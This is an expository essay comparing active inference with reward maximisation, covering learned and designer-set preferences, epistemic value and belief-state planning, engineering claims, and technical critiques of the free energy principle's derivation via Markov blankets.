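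That is a sensible way to respond to change, and it required no reward function. It would suit an agent whose designers have no particular task in mind and are content for it to settle into a routine. But the preferences record the agent's history, and the counts don't show whether the agent chose a place or got stuck there. Sajid and colleagues observe that preferences and habits acquired without reward may conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example.

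In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Friston and colleagues defend learned preferences by arguing that an agent learns which outcomes it can achieve, and that these outcomes support its viability in that environment. But achievable outcomes don't always support viability. The agent in the water could achieve 35 degrees, which didn't support its viability. They also acknowledge that an agent may settle into a niche that minimises reward, which looks perverse from the standpoint of reinforcement learning.

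This kind of learning also starts from choices made by the agent's designers. When Sajid and colleagues designed Pepper, they decided that the agent should count visits and value information from the start, and they set how much each visit should add. These choices determine how the agent's history turns into a goal, though they don't specify a destination.

### Preferences from a designer

In most working agents, a person specifies the preferences directly. Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of doing this. A *hard* preference puts nearly all the probability on one state, while a *soft* preference spreads it over several. Either kind can stay the same throughout a task, or the designer can set a different distribution for each time step to give the agent a series of intermediate targets, a method the researchers call *goal shaping*.

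The agents had to go from the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the bottom right. There were no obstacles, and the agents could see where they were, but they had to learn where each action would take them and had no direct record of the actions they had taken. Soft preferences gave more probability to squares fewer horizontal and vertical steps from the current target. Each episode lasted five time steps, including the start, so an agent could make four moves. With four possible actions for each move, there were 256 plans. Only six of them succeeded, one for each order of two moves down and two to the right.

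Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes:

| Preferences | Success in reaching the goal | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate targets | All ten agents in every episode from episode 8 onwards | One route, and less about the rest of the grid |
| Soft, with intermediate targets | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Mainly one route |
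| Soft, final goal only | At least 60% of agents in most episodes after a sharp drop near episode 50 | All six routes |
| Hard, final goal only | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall | All six routes |

Agents without intermediate targets spent 15% of the time at the goal if their preferences were soft and 14.2% if they were hard. Even the shortest route reaches the goal only at the last of the five time steps, so no agent could spend more than 20% of its time there. The two figures therefore correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents in each group, this small difference is weak evidence that soft goals are better.

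The agents with hard intermediate targets did best because the designers had specified where they should be at every step. But these agents repeated one route and learned less about the effects of other moves. Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents without intermediate targets might cope better if something blocked a route, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

These agents' failures show a problem with how they used their preferences. They scored each plan partly by its *risk*, the divergence of the states they predicted from the states they preferred. If an agent has rarely tried a plan, it doesn't know where the plan leads, so its prediction is spread over many squares. That prediction can diverge less from a concentrated preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

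Suppose the agent gives the goal a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The risk is 0.083 nats for a confident prediction of the goal, 4.605 for a confident prediction of any other square, and 1.906 for a prediction spread evenly over all nine squares. A successful plan passes through three other squares before it reaches the goal, so its total risk is 13.90. A completely unfamiliar plan looks better because its total risk is only 7.62. With hard intermediate targets, the successful plan matches its target at every step and its total risk falls to 0.33.

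The divergence causes this mistake by rewarding unpredictable outcomes. If the agent compared plans by expected surprisal instead, the successful plan would score 13.90 and the unfamiliar one 16.41, so the agent would choose correctly.

Two other features of the agents limited the damage. Unfamiliar plans had a high variational free energy, which counted against them. The agents also chose the action with the highest total probability across all plans, so they often moved in the right direction even when the single most probable plan was a bad one. Trying an unfamiliar plan also taught the agent where that plan led. Torresan and colleagues therefore see the risk term as a hidden source of exploration, alongside the novelty terms that explicitly reward learning.

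Torresan and colleagues compare choosing a preference distribution with designing a reward function. Soft and hard preferences correspond to frequent and rare rewards, and goal shaping corresponds to *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards for progress towards a goal. In larger applications, designers often include the environment's reward signal among the agent's observations and assign high rewards a high probability in the preference distribution. Torresan and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy does not by itself make an agent pursue goals, because someone has to supply the preferences.

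### Derived from the model or written into it?

An agent can derive many of its goals by combining preferences it already has with its model of how the world works. The rat in the T-maze wants to visit the cue because it has worked out that the cue will help it find food. An agent that prefers health can likewise discover that it should stay at 37 degrees.

An agent can't derive its first preference by minimising free energy, because free energy measures the fit between a model and what happens, and an agent can achieve a good fit with a body temperature around 35 degrees as well as around 37, or in a dark room as well as outdoors. Evolution, a designer or a learning rule has to favour one of these fits over the others. The generative model then contains the preference but not the reason for it, much as a constitution can contain the voting age without the reason it isn't higher or lower.

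## Does active inference do anything that reward maximisation does not?

Someone has to specify an active-inference agent's preferences, and the logarithm of a preference distribution can serve as a reward function. Advocates of active inference still claim that it improves on reward maximisation. They may mean that its agents behave differently, that it explains exploration better, or that engineers can build better agents with it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

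A comparison of active inference with reward maximisation has to give both kinds of agent the same model of the world and the same rewards for its states, then test whether they act differently. If the reward is not fixed, an observer can choose one that almost any agent maximises. Cooper and Velasquez, for example, turn expected free energy into a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs. Wei mentions a similar freedom in choosing prior beliefs, since for any reward function and any set of choices, some prior beliefs make those choices optimal.

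### When the two agree

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* answers this question for tasks with finitely many states, actions and time steps, in which the agent already knows what its actions do and which states are rewarding. It tests whether active inference produces policies that are *Bellman optimal*, meaning that no other policy earns a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. *Backward induction* finds such a policy by working out the best last action in every possible state, then the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

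Suppose the agent can observe states directly and its preferences are proportional to exp(b R), where R is the reward. Then

-G = b × (expected reward) + (entropy of future states) + constant

One nat of entropy is therefore worth 1/b units of reward. If b is 1, the agent will give up as much as 0.693 units of reward to have a coin toss send it to one of two equally good rooms instead of going straight to one of them. If b is 10, it will give up only 0.069. As b grows without limit, the plan with the lowest G is one with the highest expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties, in favour of the plan with the most varied future states. The paper describes this as keeping options open, but a coin toss between two rooms has as much entropy as a free choice between them, without giving the agent any more options.

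Even in this limit, the standard scheme, which scores fixed plans, is guaranteed to be Bellman optimal only when it looks one step ahead. Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in the red room, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 in the blue room. Instead of going through the door, the agent can take a certain reward of 0.7. The plans "door, then left lever" and "door, then right lever" each have an expected reward of 0.5, so the standard scheme takes the 0.7. Backward induction takes into account that the agent will see which room it is in before it chooses a lever, so it values the door at 1. Sophisticated inference does the same, and the paper proves that it is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps. If each action had only one possible result, a fixed plan would do just as well.

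These results also hold when states are hidden, if the agent's inferences are exact. The published version of sophisticated inference approximates those inferences to save computation, so the results are not guaranteed to hold for it.

The theorems show that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation, but only at a setting where its distinctive terms have almost no weight. At moderate values of b the two agents behave differently, and the active-inference agent may earn less reward as a result.

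### One formula in several theories

Sweeney and colleagues look for matches between expected free energy and six older frameworks. Most of the matches come from a single formula, in which an agent chooses action a with probability proportional to

p0(a) exp(-g × cost(a))

Here p0 describes the agent's habits and g is a precision. This choice rule minimises the average cost plus 1/g times the divergence from habit. In active inference the cost is G. Each match needs its own assumptions:

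| Framework | Assumptions behind the match |
|---|---|
| Bayesian decision theory | Utility is the logarithm of the preference distribution, and the agent ignores both information gain and habit |
| Resource-rational choice | G is the cost, and limited resources restrict how far the agent can depart from its habits |
| Maximum entropy principle | The agent keeps average G below a ceiling and otherwise stays as random as possible |
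| Rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a signal before errors become too large | G plays the part of the errors, and the agent's habits match how often it really takes each action |
| Stochastic optimal control | The agent treats preferred future outcomes as if it had already observed them |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | All actions are equally habitual, and -G replaces the learned value of each action |

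In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, the agent's reward includes a bonus for randomness in its own actions. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(g Q), where Q is the action's "soft" value, its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, including later bonuses. If all actions are equally habitual, an active-inference agent's choice rule has the same form, with -G in place of Q.

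The two rules can still lead to different choices, because Q includes only expected reward, while -G also includes expected information gain. Suppose two actions bring equal reward, but one also reveals the result of a coin toss, which provides 0.693 nats of information. If g and b both equal 1 and no decision depends on the coin, the reinforcement-learning agent chooses each action half the time, while the active-inference agent chooses the informative one two-thirds of the time.

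Sweeney and colleagues accept that the frameworks are "not formally identical", and they say the difference is that active inference includes information gain and the others do not. However, reinforcement learning researchers have often added rewards for information to their agents. Proponents of active inference claim that it gives a reason for including this reward and fixes its weight relative to the agent's other preferences.

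### What is information worth?

A reward maximiser doesn't need a special term in its objective to seek information. In a task with hidden states, it can treat its belief about them as the state it is in. It then works out how each possible observation would change that belief and what it would do next. An observation is valuable to this *belief-state planner* when it leads to better choices. Ronald Howard (1966) defined the value of information as the amount of reward a decision maker would give up to resolve an uncertainty. For an optimal decision maker, this value is never negative, but it can be zero.

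Epistemic value does not depend on what the agent can do with a new belief. Suppose a sealed box holds a card in one of four equally likely colours, and no later choice depends on the colour. Suppose the agent also finds a mushroom that is poisonous with probability 0.01. Eating it has a utility of 1 if it is safe and -50 if it is poisonous, and leaving it has a utility of 0. Without a test, the agent should eat the mushroom, for an expected utility of 0.49. A perfect test raises the expected utility to 0.99.

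| Fact | Information gain in nats | Value for decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The colour of the card | 1.386 | 0 |
| Whether the mushroom is poisonous | 0.056 | 0.5 |

If b is 1 and the agent has one move left, an agent that minimises G will open the box rather than take a reward of 1, while a belief-state planner will take the reward. If b is 2, the active-inference agent also takes the reward, but it would open the box for a card with eight possible colours. In the mushroom example, an agent that scores fixed plans makes the opposite mistake. It values the test only for its information, so it would give up at most 0.056 for a test worth 0.5.

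Whether epistemic value stands in for the usefulness of information or adds a separate taste for it depends on how the agent plans. Wei's analysis distinguishes four kinds of planner:

| | Reward only | Reward plus information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as if its beliefs will not respond to observations | Naive planner | Standard active inference |
| Plans for changes in its beliefs | Optimal belief-state planner | Sophisticated inference |

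The naive planner updates its beliefs when observations arrive, but compares plans as if it will not. Wei proves that the advantage of planning for the next observation is at most proportional to the square root of the information that observation provides. An agent therefore loses nothing by leaving an uninformative observation out of its planning. The result gives only an upper bound, because a very informative observation could be worth a great deal or, like the colour of the card, nothing at all.

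Wei's main theorem compares how much reward the naive planner and the standard active-inference agent could lose relative to the optimal planner. Let d be the *discount factor*, which sets how much the agent values a reward one step later, M the largest possible reward and I the average information gain per step. Apart from a factor that multiplies both expressions, the part of the possible loss due to information is at most

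naive planner: d M I / (1 - d)^2

standard active inference: d M I / (1 - d)^2 - I / (1 - d)

If M is 1, the information bonus lowers this limit by 11% when d is 0.9, but by only 1% when d is 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The designer must have set the preferences so that information doesn't distract the agent from reward. The active-inference agent's choices must be at least as close to optimal, on one measure, as the naive planner's. Every step must also provide at least 2 nats of information, equivalent to identifying one of more than seven equally likely possibilities. A T-maze with two possible food locations never provides more than 0.693 nats. Wei calls the bounds conservative, and a smaller upper bound on the loss does not prove that the actual loss is smaller. The theorem makes it reasonable to see epistemic value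 as a rough correction for naive planning, but it doesn't show that the correction earns more reward in any particular task.

Sophisticated inference has no such error to correct, because it already accounts for what the agent will be able to do with new information. It then adds the information gain, so epistemic value in a sophisticated agent is a separate preference for information. Wei points out that with this addition, the agent no longer matches the optimal planner.

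A bonus for learning is largest when the agent is ignorant, whereas a reward maximiser generally gains more from more certain beliefs. Suppose one room contains a coin that always shows heads, and another contains a coin that a machine tosses again before every look. An agent with the bonus prefers the second room, where it gains 0.693 nats of information at each step for ever, even though neither coin matters. Wei describes an alternative called *active sensing*, which rewards the agent for how certain its beliefs are instead of how much they change. Such an agent would be indifferent between the rooms, because in both it ends each step knowing how the coin landed.

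The coin example also shows that what counts as information depends heavily on which variables the designer chooses. Even random static on a screen provides endless information if the model treats the pattern as a hidden state rather than as noise.

The best practical argument for the bonus is that nobody can run the optimal planner on a large problem. Sweeney and colleagues note that planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete even over a fixed number of steps, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. An agent that can look only two moves ahead has no reason to pick up a map that would help it in twenty moves, but a bonus for information may lead it to do so. On this argument, epistemic value is a shortcut that competes with others. One older method plans as if the agent will see the true state at the next step, so it never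 acts to gather information. Another, which Cassandra and colleagues used for robot navigation in 1996, switches to reducing uncertainty when the robot's current belief is uncertain enough.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* cites, as evidence that people don't purely maximise reward, experiments in which people explored both at random and in a directed way. But the paper acknowledges that exploring generally earns more reward in the long run, so a belief-state planner would often explore too. A better test of whether people value information for its own sake would offer them information that no later choice could depend on. They would probably often want it, since people like to hear the answer to a quiz question after the quiz has ended. That would count against the view that people care only about prizes, but it wouldn't show that they measure their curiosity in nats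 or trade it against reward at a fixed rate.

### Are risk and ambiguity more basic?

A defender of active inference can object that all this treats reward maximisation as the standard and curiosity as an addition that needs a justification. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue instead that minimising risk and ambiguity is the basic description of agency, and that reward maximisation is the same objective with terms left out.

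They start with a probability distribution P over everything that could happen to an agent and its surroundings, which they divide into external states s, observations o and actions a. Let h be the agent's history so far. They interpret P(s,o|h), the probabilities of states and observations given that history, as the agent's preferences. They interpret P(s,o|a,h), which is also conditioned on a course of action, as its predictions.

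The crucial assumption is that the agent is *precise*, which means that a sufficiently detailed account of external events determines everything it observes and does. Da Costa and colleagues consider this reasonable for people, whose behaviour takes place on the scale of classical mechanics. With a further technical assumption about the number of possible histories, they derive

-ln P(a|h) = risk + ambiguity

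The agent's most probable actions are therefore those with the lowest sum of risk and ambiguity. The expression written in terms of reward and information gain is only a lower bound on this sum.

However, the preferences in this derivation come from the agent's own behaviour. Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and each turn leads to its own sequence of events. By definition, the agent "prefers" the left-hand sequence with probability 0.8. The risk of turning left is -ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats, and that of turning right is 1.609 nats. Converting these numbers back into probabilities gives 0.8 and 0.2. The equation is correct, but it doesn't explain why the agent usually turns left, and it would be equally correct for a reward maximiser. Da Costa and colleagues regard this generality as a strength. They say one can rewrite any reinforcement-learning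 agent that meets their assumptions as an active-inference agent.

Assuming a precise agent also makes the ambiguity term redundant. If external events determine what the agent observes, knowing those events leaves no uncertainty about its observations, so ambiguity is zero. The 2023 derivation from physics had much the same problem. Wei adds that it is an open question whether real environments satisfy the assumption.

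When a designer chooses the preferences instead of reading them off from behaviour, risk and ambiguity become a decision rule that one can compare with others. Da Costa and colleagues do this in a T-maze where one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. The agent has two moves and, unlike the rat in the earlier T-maze, can leave an arm after entering it. They describe three agents:

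| Agent | First move | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Visits the cue | $1,000 for certain |
| Reward maximiser | Picks any location at random, including the centre | Varies, and is worse on average if it stays at the centre |
| Reward plus information gain | Visits the cue or an arm at random | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, with equal probability |

They conclude that only active inference both values information and avoids risk, but the reward maximiser they compare it with considers only the reward from its next move. If it planned both moves, it would never stay at the centre, even without a bonus for information. Staying there first earns an average of nothing. Visiting the cue first earns $1,000, and entering an arm first earns either $2,000 or nothing, an average of $1,000.

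The claim about risk also has a problem, because the formula does not favour the cue over an arm under the preferences that Da Costa and colleagues use. They give the gain and the loss equal and opposite weights on the logarithmic scale of preferences, so entering an arm has the same average log preference as visiting the cue. In both cases, the agent is certain where it will be and thinks the money is equally likely to be on either side, so the entropy of its predictions is also the same. Neither place is ambiguous. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* also proves that, when rewards are equal and states are observable, an active-inference agent chooses the plan with more varied results, which is the opposite of caution.

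A designer who wants a cautious agent has to make losses count for more than gains. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the reward maximiser would behave like their active-inference agent if it counted the loss as 1,001 and received a penalty of 1 for staying at the centre. They object that the designer has no basis for choosing between 1,001 and 1,005. This is a fair objection to reward functions, but it applies equally to preference distributions.

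Ambiguity does lead to different behaviour in some cases. Da Costa and colleagues connect it with the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to look for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. Suppose the keys are in the dark with probability 0.8 and under the light with probability 0.2. If the keys are where the person looks, a search always finds them under the light but only half the time in the dark. The person has time for one search, finding the keys is worth 1 unit, and b is 1.

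| Place | Chance of finding the keys | Information gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the light | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| In the dark | 0.4 | 0.118 | 0.518 |

A reward maximiser searches for the keys in the dark, where it is twice as likely to find them. An active-inference agent searches under the light unless finding the keys is worth more than about 1.91 units. A psychologist might welcome this result in a model of human search, but the designer of a rescue robot would want to avoid it.

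### Do active-inference agents perform better?

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* reports that active-inference agents have often, but not always, matched or beaten reinforcement learning in tasks that involve collecting reward. It mentions marked improvements in volatile environments, citing 2021 work by Marković and colleagues on *multi-armed bandits*, tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts.

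To learn from such results, we need to know which part of the agent produced the advantage. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Friston and colleagues tested three agents on modified versions of the frozen lake. The first used active inference. The second used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each state and sometimes acts at random. The third was a Bayesian reinforcement learner, which kept a probability distribution over possible models of the world. It explored by *Thompson sampling*, drawing one model at random from that distribution and acting as if it were true.

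The active-inference, Q-learning and Bayesian reinforcement-learning agents all coped when the lake stayed the same. When it changed, the active-inference agent succeeded, which Friston and colleagues attributed to its replanning as it went along. When they removed the reward signal, the active-inference agent explored to improve its model, and the Q-learning agent did not. But the Bayesian agent explored in a similar way without minimising expected free energy, so keeping track of uncertainty about the world was evidently enough to produce this kind of exploration.

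Removing the reward is also a strange way to test a reward maximiser, because every action then maximises reward equally well. Friston and colleagues say the simulations are meant to illustrate concepts, and note that they could have used more capable reinforcement learners that recognise changes of context.

The method of planning can matter more than the objective. In the Reactivity Maze, sophisticated inference earned far more than standard planning, although both minimised expected free energy. Other parts of active inference also work well in systems that maximise reward. Sweeney and colleagues cite Dreamer and MBPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that learn a model of the world and train on simulated experience, and report strong results for such methods in complex environments. They also discuss Cicero, which outperformed international players at the strategy game Diplomacy. Its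 algorithm improved its play while penalising divergence from a policy learned from people. This penalty has the same form as active inference's penalty for departing from habits, but the algorithm maximises reward instead of minimising expected free energy.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the most detailed recent engineering argument for active inference. It begins with robot football, where a team of toddlers would probably beat the current humanoid robot champions. Robots have to cope with irregular data, strict deadlines, limited batteries and a changing number of objects to track. Designers usually build separate modules for perception, planning, control and learning, and must make each one robust to all these conditions.

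De Vries proposes replacing the modules with one generative model, laid out as a network called a *factor graph*. Each node stands for one factor of the model and exchanges messages with its neighbours. In *reactive message passing*, a node updates whenever a new message arrives, without waiting for a central schedule. If a robot footballer has to shoot before the calculation finishes, it acts on its current beliefs. If its battery runs low, the nodes exchange fewer messages and the beliefs become less accurate, but the system keeps working. If a camera fails, the failure may affect only one part of the network.

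These properties would be valuable, but they come from how the robot performs inference. A reward maximiser could share many of them, since engineers can also solve control problems by passing messages in a probabilistic model. The objective leads a player that can't see the ball to move to get a better view before it acts, because this lowers its expected free energy. A belief-state planner would make the same move if a better view would improve its later choices.

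De Vries also argues that active inference avoids the difficulty of designing a reward function, because the agent always minimises the same quantity. But that quantity depends on a preference model, which de Vries's main discussion assumes an engineer will specify. An engineer who would struggle to design a reward function for a football-playing robot will also struggle to specify which future states of the match the robot should prefer.

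A more persuasive argument concerns how agents represent uncertainty. Some learning systems reduce it to a single number for surprise or novelty. De Vries points out that this number shows that the system is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about, so the system can't use it to work out which action would help. An agent with a full probability distribution over the state of the world can work this out. This is a good reason to build agents with probabilistic models, whether they minimise expected free energy or maximise reward.

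De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated". Small experiments have demonstrated most of the claimed advantages, but nobody has yet stress-tested them in large physical systems that run in real time. To test the objective itself, researchers could give two robots the same world model and message-passing system, then have one minimise expected free energy and the other maximise reward.

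## Must every system that persists minimise free energy?

Engineers can test active inference on robots without settling whether the free energy principle is true of nature. If the principle is true, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings must minimise free energy, and an animal does so when it acts to make its model's predictions come true.

Defenders of the principle derive it from the physics of random motion. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) reverse the familiar biological question of what things must do in order to exist. They ask what things must do if they exist, and call the principle almost tautological. Critics have found steps in the derivation that don't follow, and defenders have repaired some of them by narrowing the claim.

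### The derivation

The argument starts with a system whose variables have a regular drift, called the *flow*, and random noise that also disturbs them. Suppose a body's temperature drifts towards 37 degrees at a rate of half the remaining difference per hour, while noise pushes it up and down. Over time, the distribution of its temperature settles into a fixed bell curve around 37. The system is then in a *steady state*, and the curve is its long-run density. If the noise strength (half the variance it adds per hour) is 0.02, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees.

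The curve gives every temperature a surprisal. At 36 degrees, surprisal falls by 25 nats per degree of warming. Multiplying 25 by the noise strength gives 0.5, which is exactly the rate at which the temperature drifts upwards. The two match because noise would spread the temperatures out for ever if the drift did not push them back towards the more probable ones. In a steady state, we can therefore always rewrite the drift as descent on surprisal. This is also true of a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature.

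With two or more variables, the flow can also circulate among equally probable states, as a marble can roll round the inside of a bowl without getting any lower. Physicists call this *solenoidal flow*, and it matters for living things because heartbeats and breathing are cycles. The general formula, leaving out a small correction, is

flow = circulation - (noise strength) × (slope of surprisal)

This step assumes that the system has a steady state and that its noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one moment to the next. The simplest versions also assume that the strengths of the noise and the circulation are the same in every state.

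The next step divides the variables into four groups. *External* states are in the surroundings, *internal* states are inside the system, and *sensory* and *active* states lie between them. Internal states have no direct effect on external or sensory ones, and external states have no direct effect on active or internal ones. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) gives the example of a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is sensory, the volume of the mercury is active and the height of the column is internal.

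The sensory and active states must also form a *Markov blanket*, which means that once we know their values, the internal states give no further information about the external states. For example, someone who already knows the temperature and volume of the mercury in a thermometer learns nothing more about the air from the height of the column.

The argument then links the inside of the system to beliefs about the outside. For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Suppose that when the mercury is at 20 degrees, the column is 100 millimetres high on average and the air is usually close to 20 degrees. When the mercury is at 25 degrees, the column averages 125 millimetres and the air is usually close to 25. We can then treat an average height of 125 millimetres as encoding the belief that the air is at about 25 degrees.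 This assumes that different distributions of external states go with different internal averages. If the column reached the top of the tube at 40 degrees, it would have the same height at 45 and 50, and we couldn't tell which belief it encoded.

The last step uses a result from Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), which expresses the flow of one group of states, averaged over others, in terms of the slopes of a long-run density that leaves those others out. If the circulation doesn't link the inside to the outside, the average flow of the internal and active states descends the surprisal of the system's own states. The argument defines the encoded belief as the true posterior, so the divergence between them is zero. Free energy therefore equals surprisal, so the average flow descends free energy too.

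### What "looks like" inference means

The conclusion is that the internal states look as if they infer the external ones, and the active states look as if they act to make those inferences come true. This requires little of a system. For example, Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that we can regard a thermometer either as a physical system responding to forces or as a device that infers the air temperature; both descriptions fit the same motion of the mercury.

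The physical argument also resembles ordinary variational inference less than the shared formula suggests. When the agent that felt discomfort revised its belief, its free energy fell only because the belief moved closer to the posterior. In the physical argument, the divergence between belief and posterior is always zero, so free energy falls only when surprisal does. The 2022 restatement acknowledges this difference and asks whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". Its answer depends on treating whole paths instead of momentary states.

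### Steps that do not follow

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) give the most detailed criticism of the early derivation in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They examine a version that Friston published in 2013 and find that the literature uses two definitions of a Markov blanket. The first requires that the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, and the second that they are statistically independent given the blanket's state. In his 2019 monograph, Friston claimed that the first condition implies the second.

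To see why it might not, imagine two people in separate rooms who can affect each other only by passing notes under a door. Both remember earlier notes, so their thoughts have more in common than you could tell from the current note. Someone who has read that note can still learn more about one person by questioning the other.

Biehl and colleagues prove the point with a system of four variables, one from each group. Each variable returns towards zero at a rate of 1, and each permitted influence has a strength of -2/3. From their figures, one can calculate the correlation that remains between the internal and external variables once the other two are known. They also construct a system with the opposite property:

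| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence between inside and outside | None | About -0.08 in each direction |
| Correlation once the blanket is known | 0.153 | 0 |

In the second system, the inside and outside affect each other directly, but the effects on their correlation cancel exactly. So neither definition of a blanket implies the other.

Another objection is that the encoded belief need not equal the posterior. The 2013 argument for their equality relies on the divergence between them having zero slope, but zero slope only means that the divergence is constant. The error of a clock that is always three hours slow, for example, also has zero slope. Biehl and colleagues construct examples in which the divergence is constant and as large as one likes. They also show that a suitable belief need not exist if it can depend only on the actual internal state.

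Later versions avoid this last problem by letting the average internal state for each blanket state encode the belief. Biehl and colleagues reply that this average depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why we should say the inside of the system holds the belief. In the thermometer, we could calculate the average height of the column from the temperature and volume of the mercury, without looking at the column.

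In their response, Friston and colleagues accept that a lack of direct influence doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket. They restrict the principle to systems that meet both conditions, and give a form of flow that is sufficient for this. This flow has no circulation between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other, but it can have circulation within each side. This matters because Biehl and colleagues had shown that a stricter condition in earlier papers prevented sensory states from directly affecting internal states.

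They answer that the size of the divergence makes no difference to the motion if it is constant, because only slopes affect motion. That is correct, but it doesn't make the belief accurate. They also concede that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. Defining the belief as the exact posterior removes the divergence, but then one can't specify what form the belief takes. With a specified form, such as a bell curve, they claim only that the system approximates approximate inference.

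The response therefore preserves a narrower principle, which applies only to systems with the right kind of Markov blanket, not to every system that persists.

### How restrictive are the conditions?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for such blankets in linear systems, where each variable's influence is proportional to its value. They chose these systems because they allow exact calculations and their long-run density is always a bell curve, the case for which most of the theory was developed.

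They found that Markov blankets are a good approximation when influences are weak. In a system with four variables and influences of 0.1, their formula gives a correlation of only about 0.005 between inside and outside once the blanket is known. Exact blankets are much rarer because they require either particular influences to cancel out or special arrangements, such as a loop in which each group affects only the next. Most of these arrangements fail when influences are stronger.

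The condition on circulation is more restrictive. If there is no circulation between any of the four groups, any two groups in these systems must affect each other equally. A lizard's skin would have to affect the sun as strongly as the sun affects the skin. Aguilera and colleagues point out that living things depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings.

The form of flow that Friston, Da Costa and Parr propose relaxes this symmetry by allowing circulation between external and sensory states and between internal and active states. But it doesn't help much in weakly coupled linear systems because, according to their equations, the direct effect of sensory states on internal states is the product of two small quantities. If the other influences are about 0.1, this effect can be only about 0.01.

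In response, Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derive exactly when a lack of direct influence produces a blanket, for any system whose long-run density is a bell curve. They leave open whether realistic systems meet these conditions. Aguilera, Poc-López, Heins and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested two standard nonlinear models, a pair of coupled Lorenz systems and an Ising model (a network of units that switch between two states). Having few connections did not guarantee a blanket in either model. The Ising model also tended to be further from having a blanket when it was further from equilibrium. That is awkward for a theory of life, because living things stay far from equilibrium.

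### The average flow and the flow of the average

Aguilera and colleagues argue that even when a system has the right kind of blanket, the average flow may reveal little about its behaviour. For example, suppose there is one external variable and one blanket variable. Each returns towards zero at a rate of 1 and pulls the other with a strength of 0.1, and the noise is the same for both. When the blanket variable is 2, the most likely external value is 0.2, and the average flow of the external variable is zero because the pull from the blanket balances the return towards zero.

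The blanket variable is falling towards zero, and the most likely external value falls with it, initially by about 0.2 per unit of time. The average flow does not include this fall because it holds the blanket variable fixed, so it suggests that the external variable will stay at 0.2.

Aguilera and colleagues simulated a larger system with two internal variables, two external ones, one sensory variable and one active one. They compared the most likely external state, given the blanket, with a path that followed the average flow. Unlike the most likely state, this path wandered off at random, and the two separated even when the noise was very small. In another example, the variables spiralled in towards a resting point, but the average flow pointed away from it.

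In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept these results. They blame an unfortunate choice of notation in an earlier paper for the impression that the average flow and the flow of the average are the same. In their view, the principle never required the two to be the same, and it leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way.

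This answers the charge of mathematical error, but it abandons the claim, made in other papers such as *A tale of two densities*, that a system with a Markov blanket must move towards its least surprising states. A biologist reading that claim would expect to learn something about where an animal will go next. If the principle concerns only an average over many possible histories, it may be true and still predict any one of them poorly.

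### From states to paths

The two people who pass notes also illustrate a problem with memory. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, credits Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo with pointing it out. If the senses and muscles form a Markov blanket at each moment, a brain can't contain more information about the world than its senses and muscles do at that moment. Someone who closes their eyes could then know only as much about the room as the surface of their body revealed. Defenders reply that memories change slowly, so we can treat them as fixed over short periods and apply the principle to the faster variables. That might work for habits learned over years, but it is less convincing for something a person saw two seconds ago.

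A better solution is to define the blanket over whole histories. If two people communicate only by passing notes, someone who has read every note and knows what both were thinking at the start can learn nothing more about one by questioning the other. The restatement by Friston and colleagues proves the equivalent result for physical systems, without assuming a steady state. If the inside and outside do not affect each other directly and their noise is independent, their paths are independent given their starting states and the path of the blanket.

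Defining the blanket over paths answers the objection that a lack of direct influence doesn't produce a blanket, because it does produce one over paths. This definition also allows for memory, since an internal state can retain information from earlier in the blanket's history. Da Costa now regards a blanket over paths as the proper way to define a boundary (*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, 2023).

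The same restatement also keeps a version based on steady states, and excludes Biehl and colleagues' first counterexample by definition. In that system, the direct effect of the inside on the outside is the sum of three terms, 0.141, 0.046 and -0.187, which cancel. Under the restatement, an influence is absent only if every such term is zero by itself, and other systems are described as edge cases. This makes the derivation valid, but "edge cases" is the wrong description. Biehl and colleagues show that in their family of systems, almost every choice of strengths leaves inside and outside correlated, so the systems with a blanket are the exceptions.

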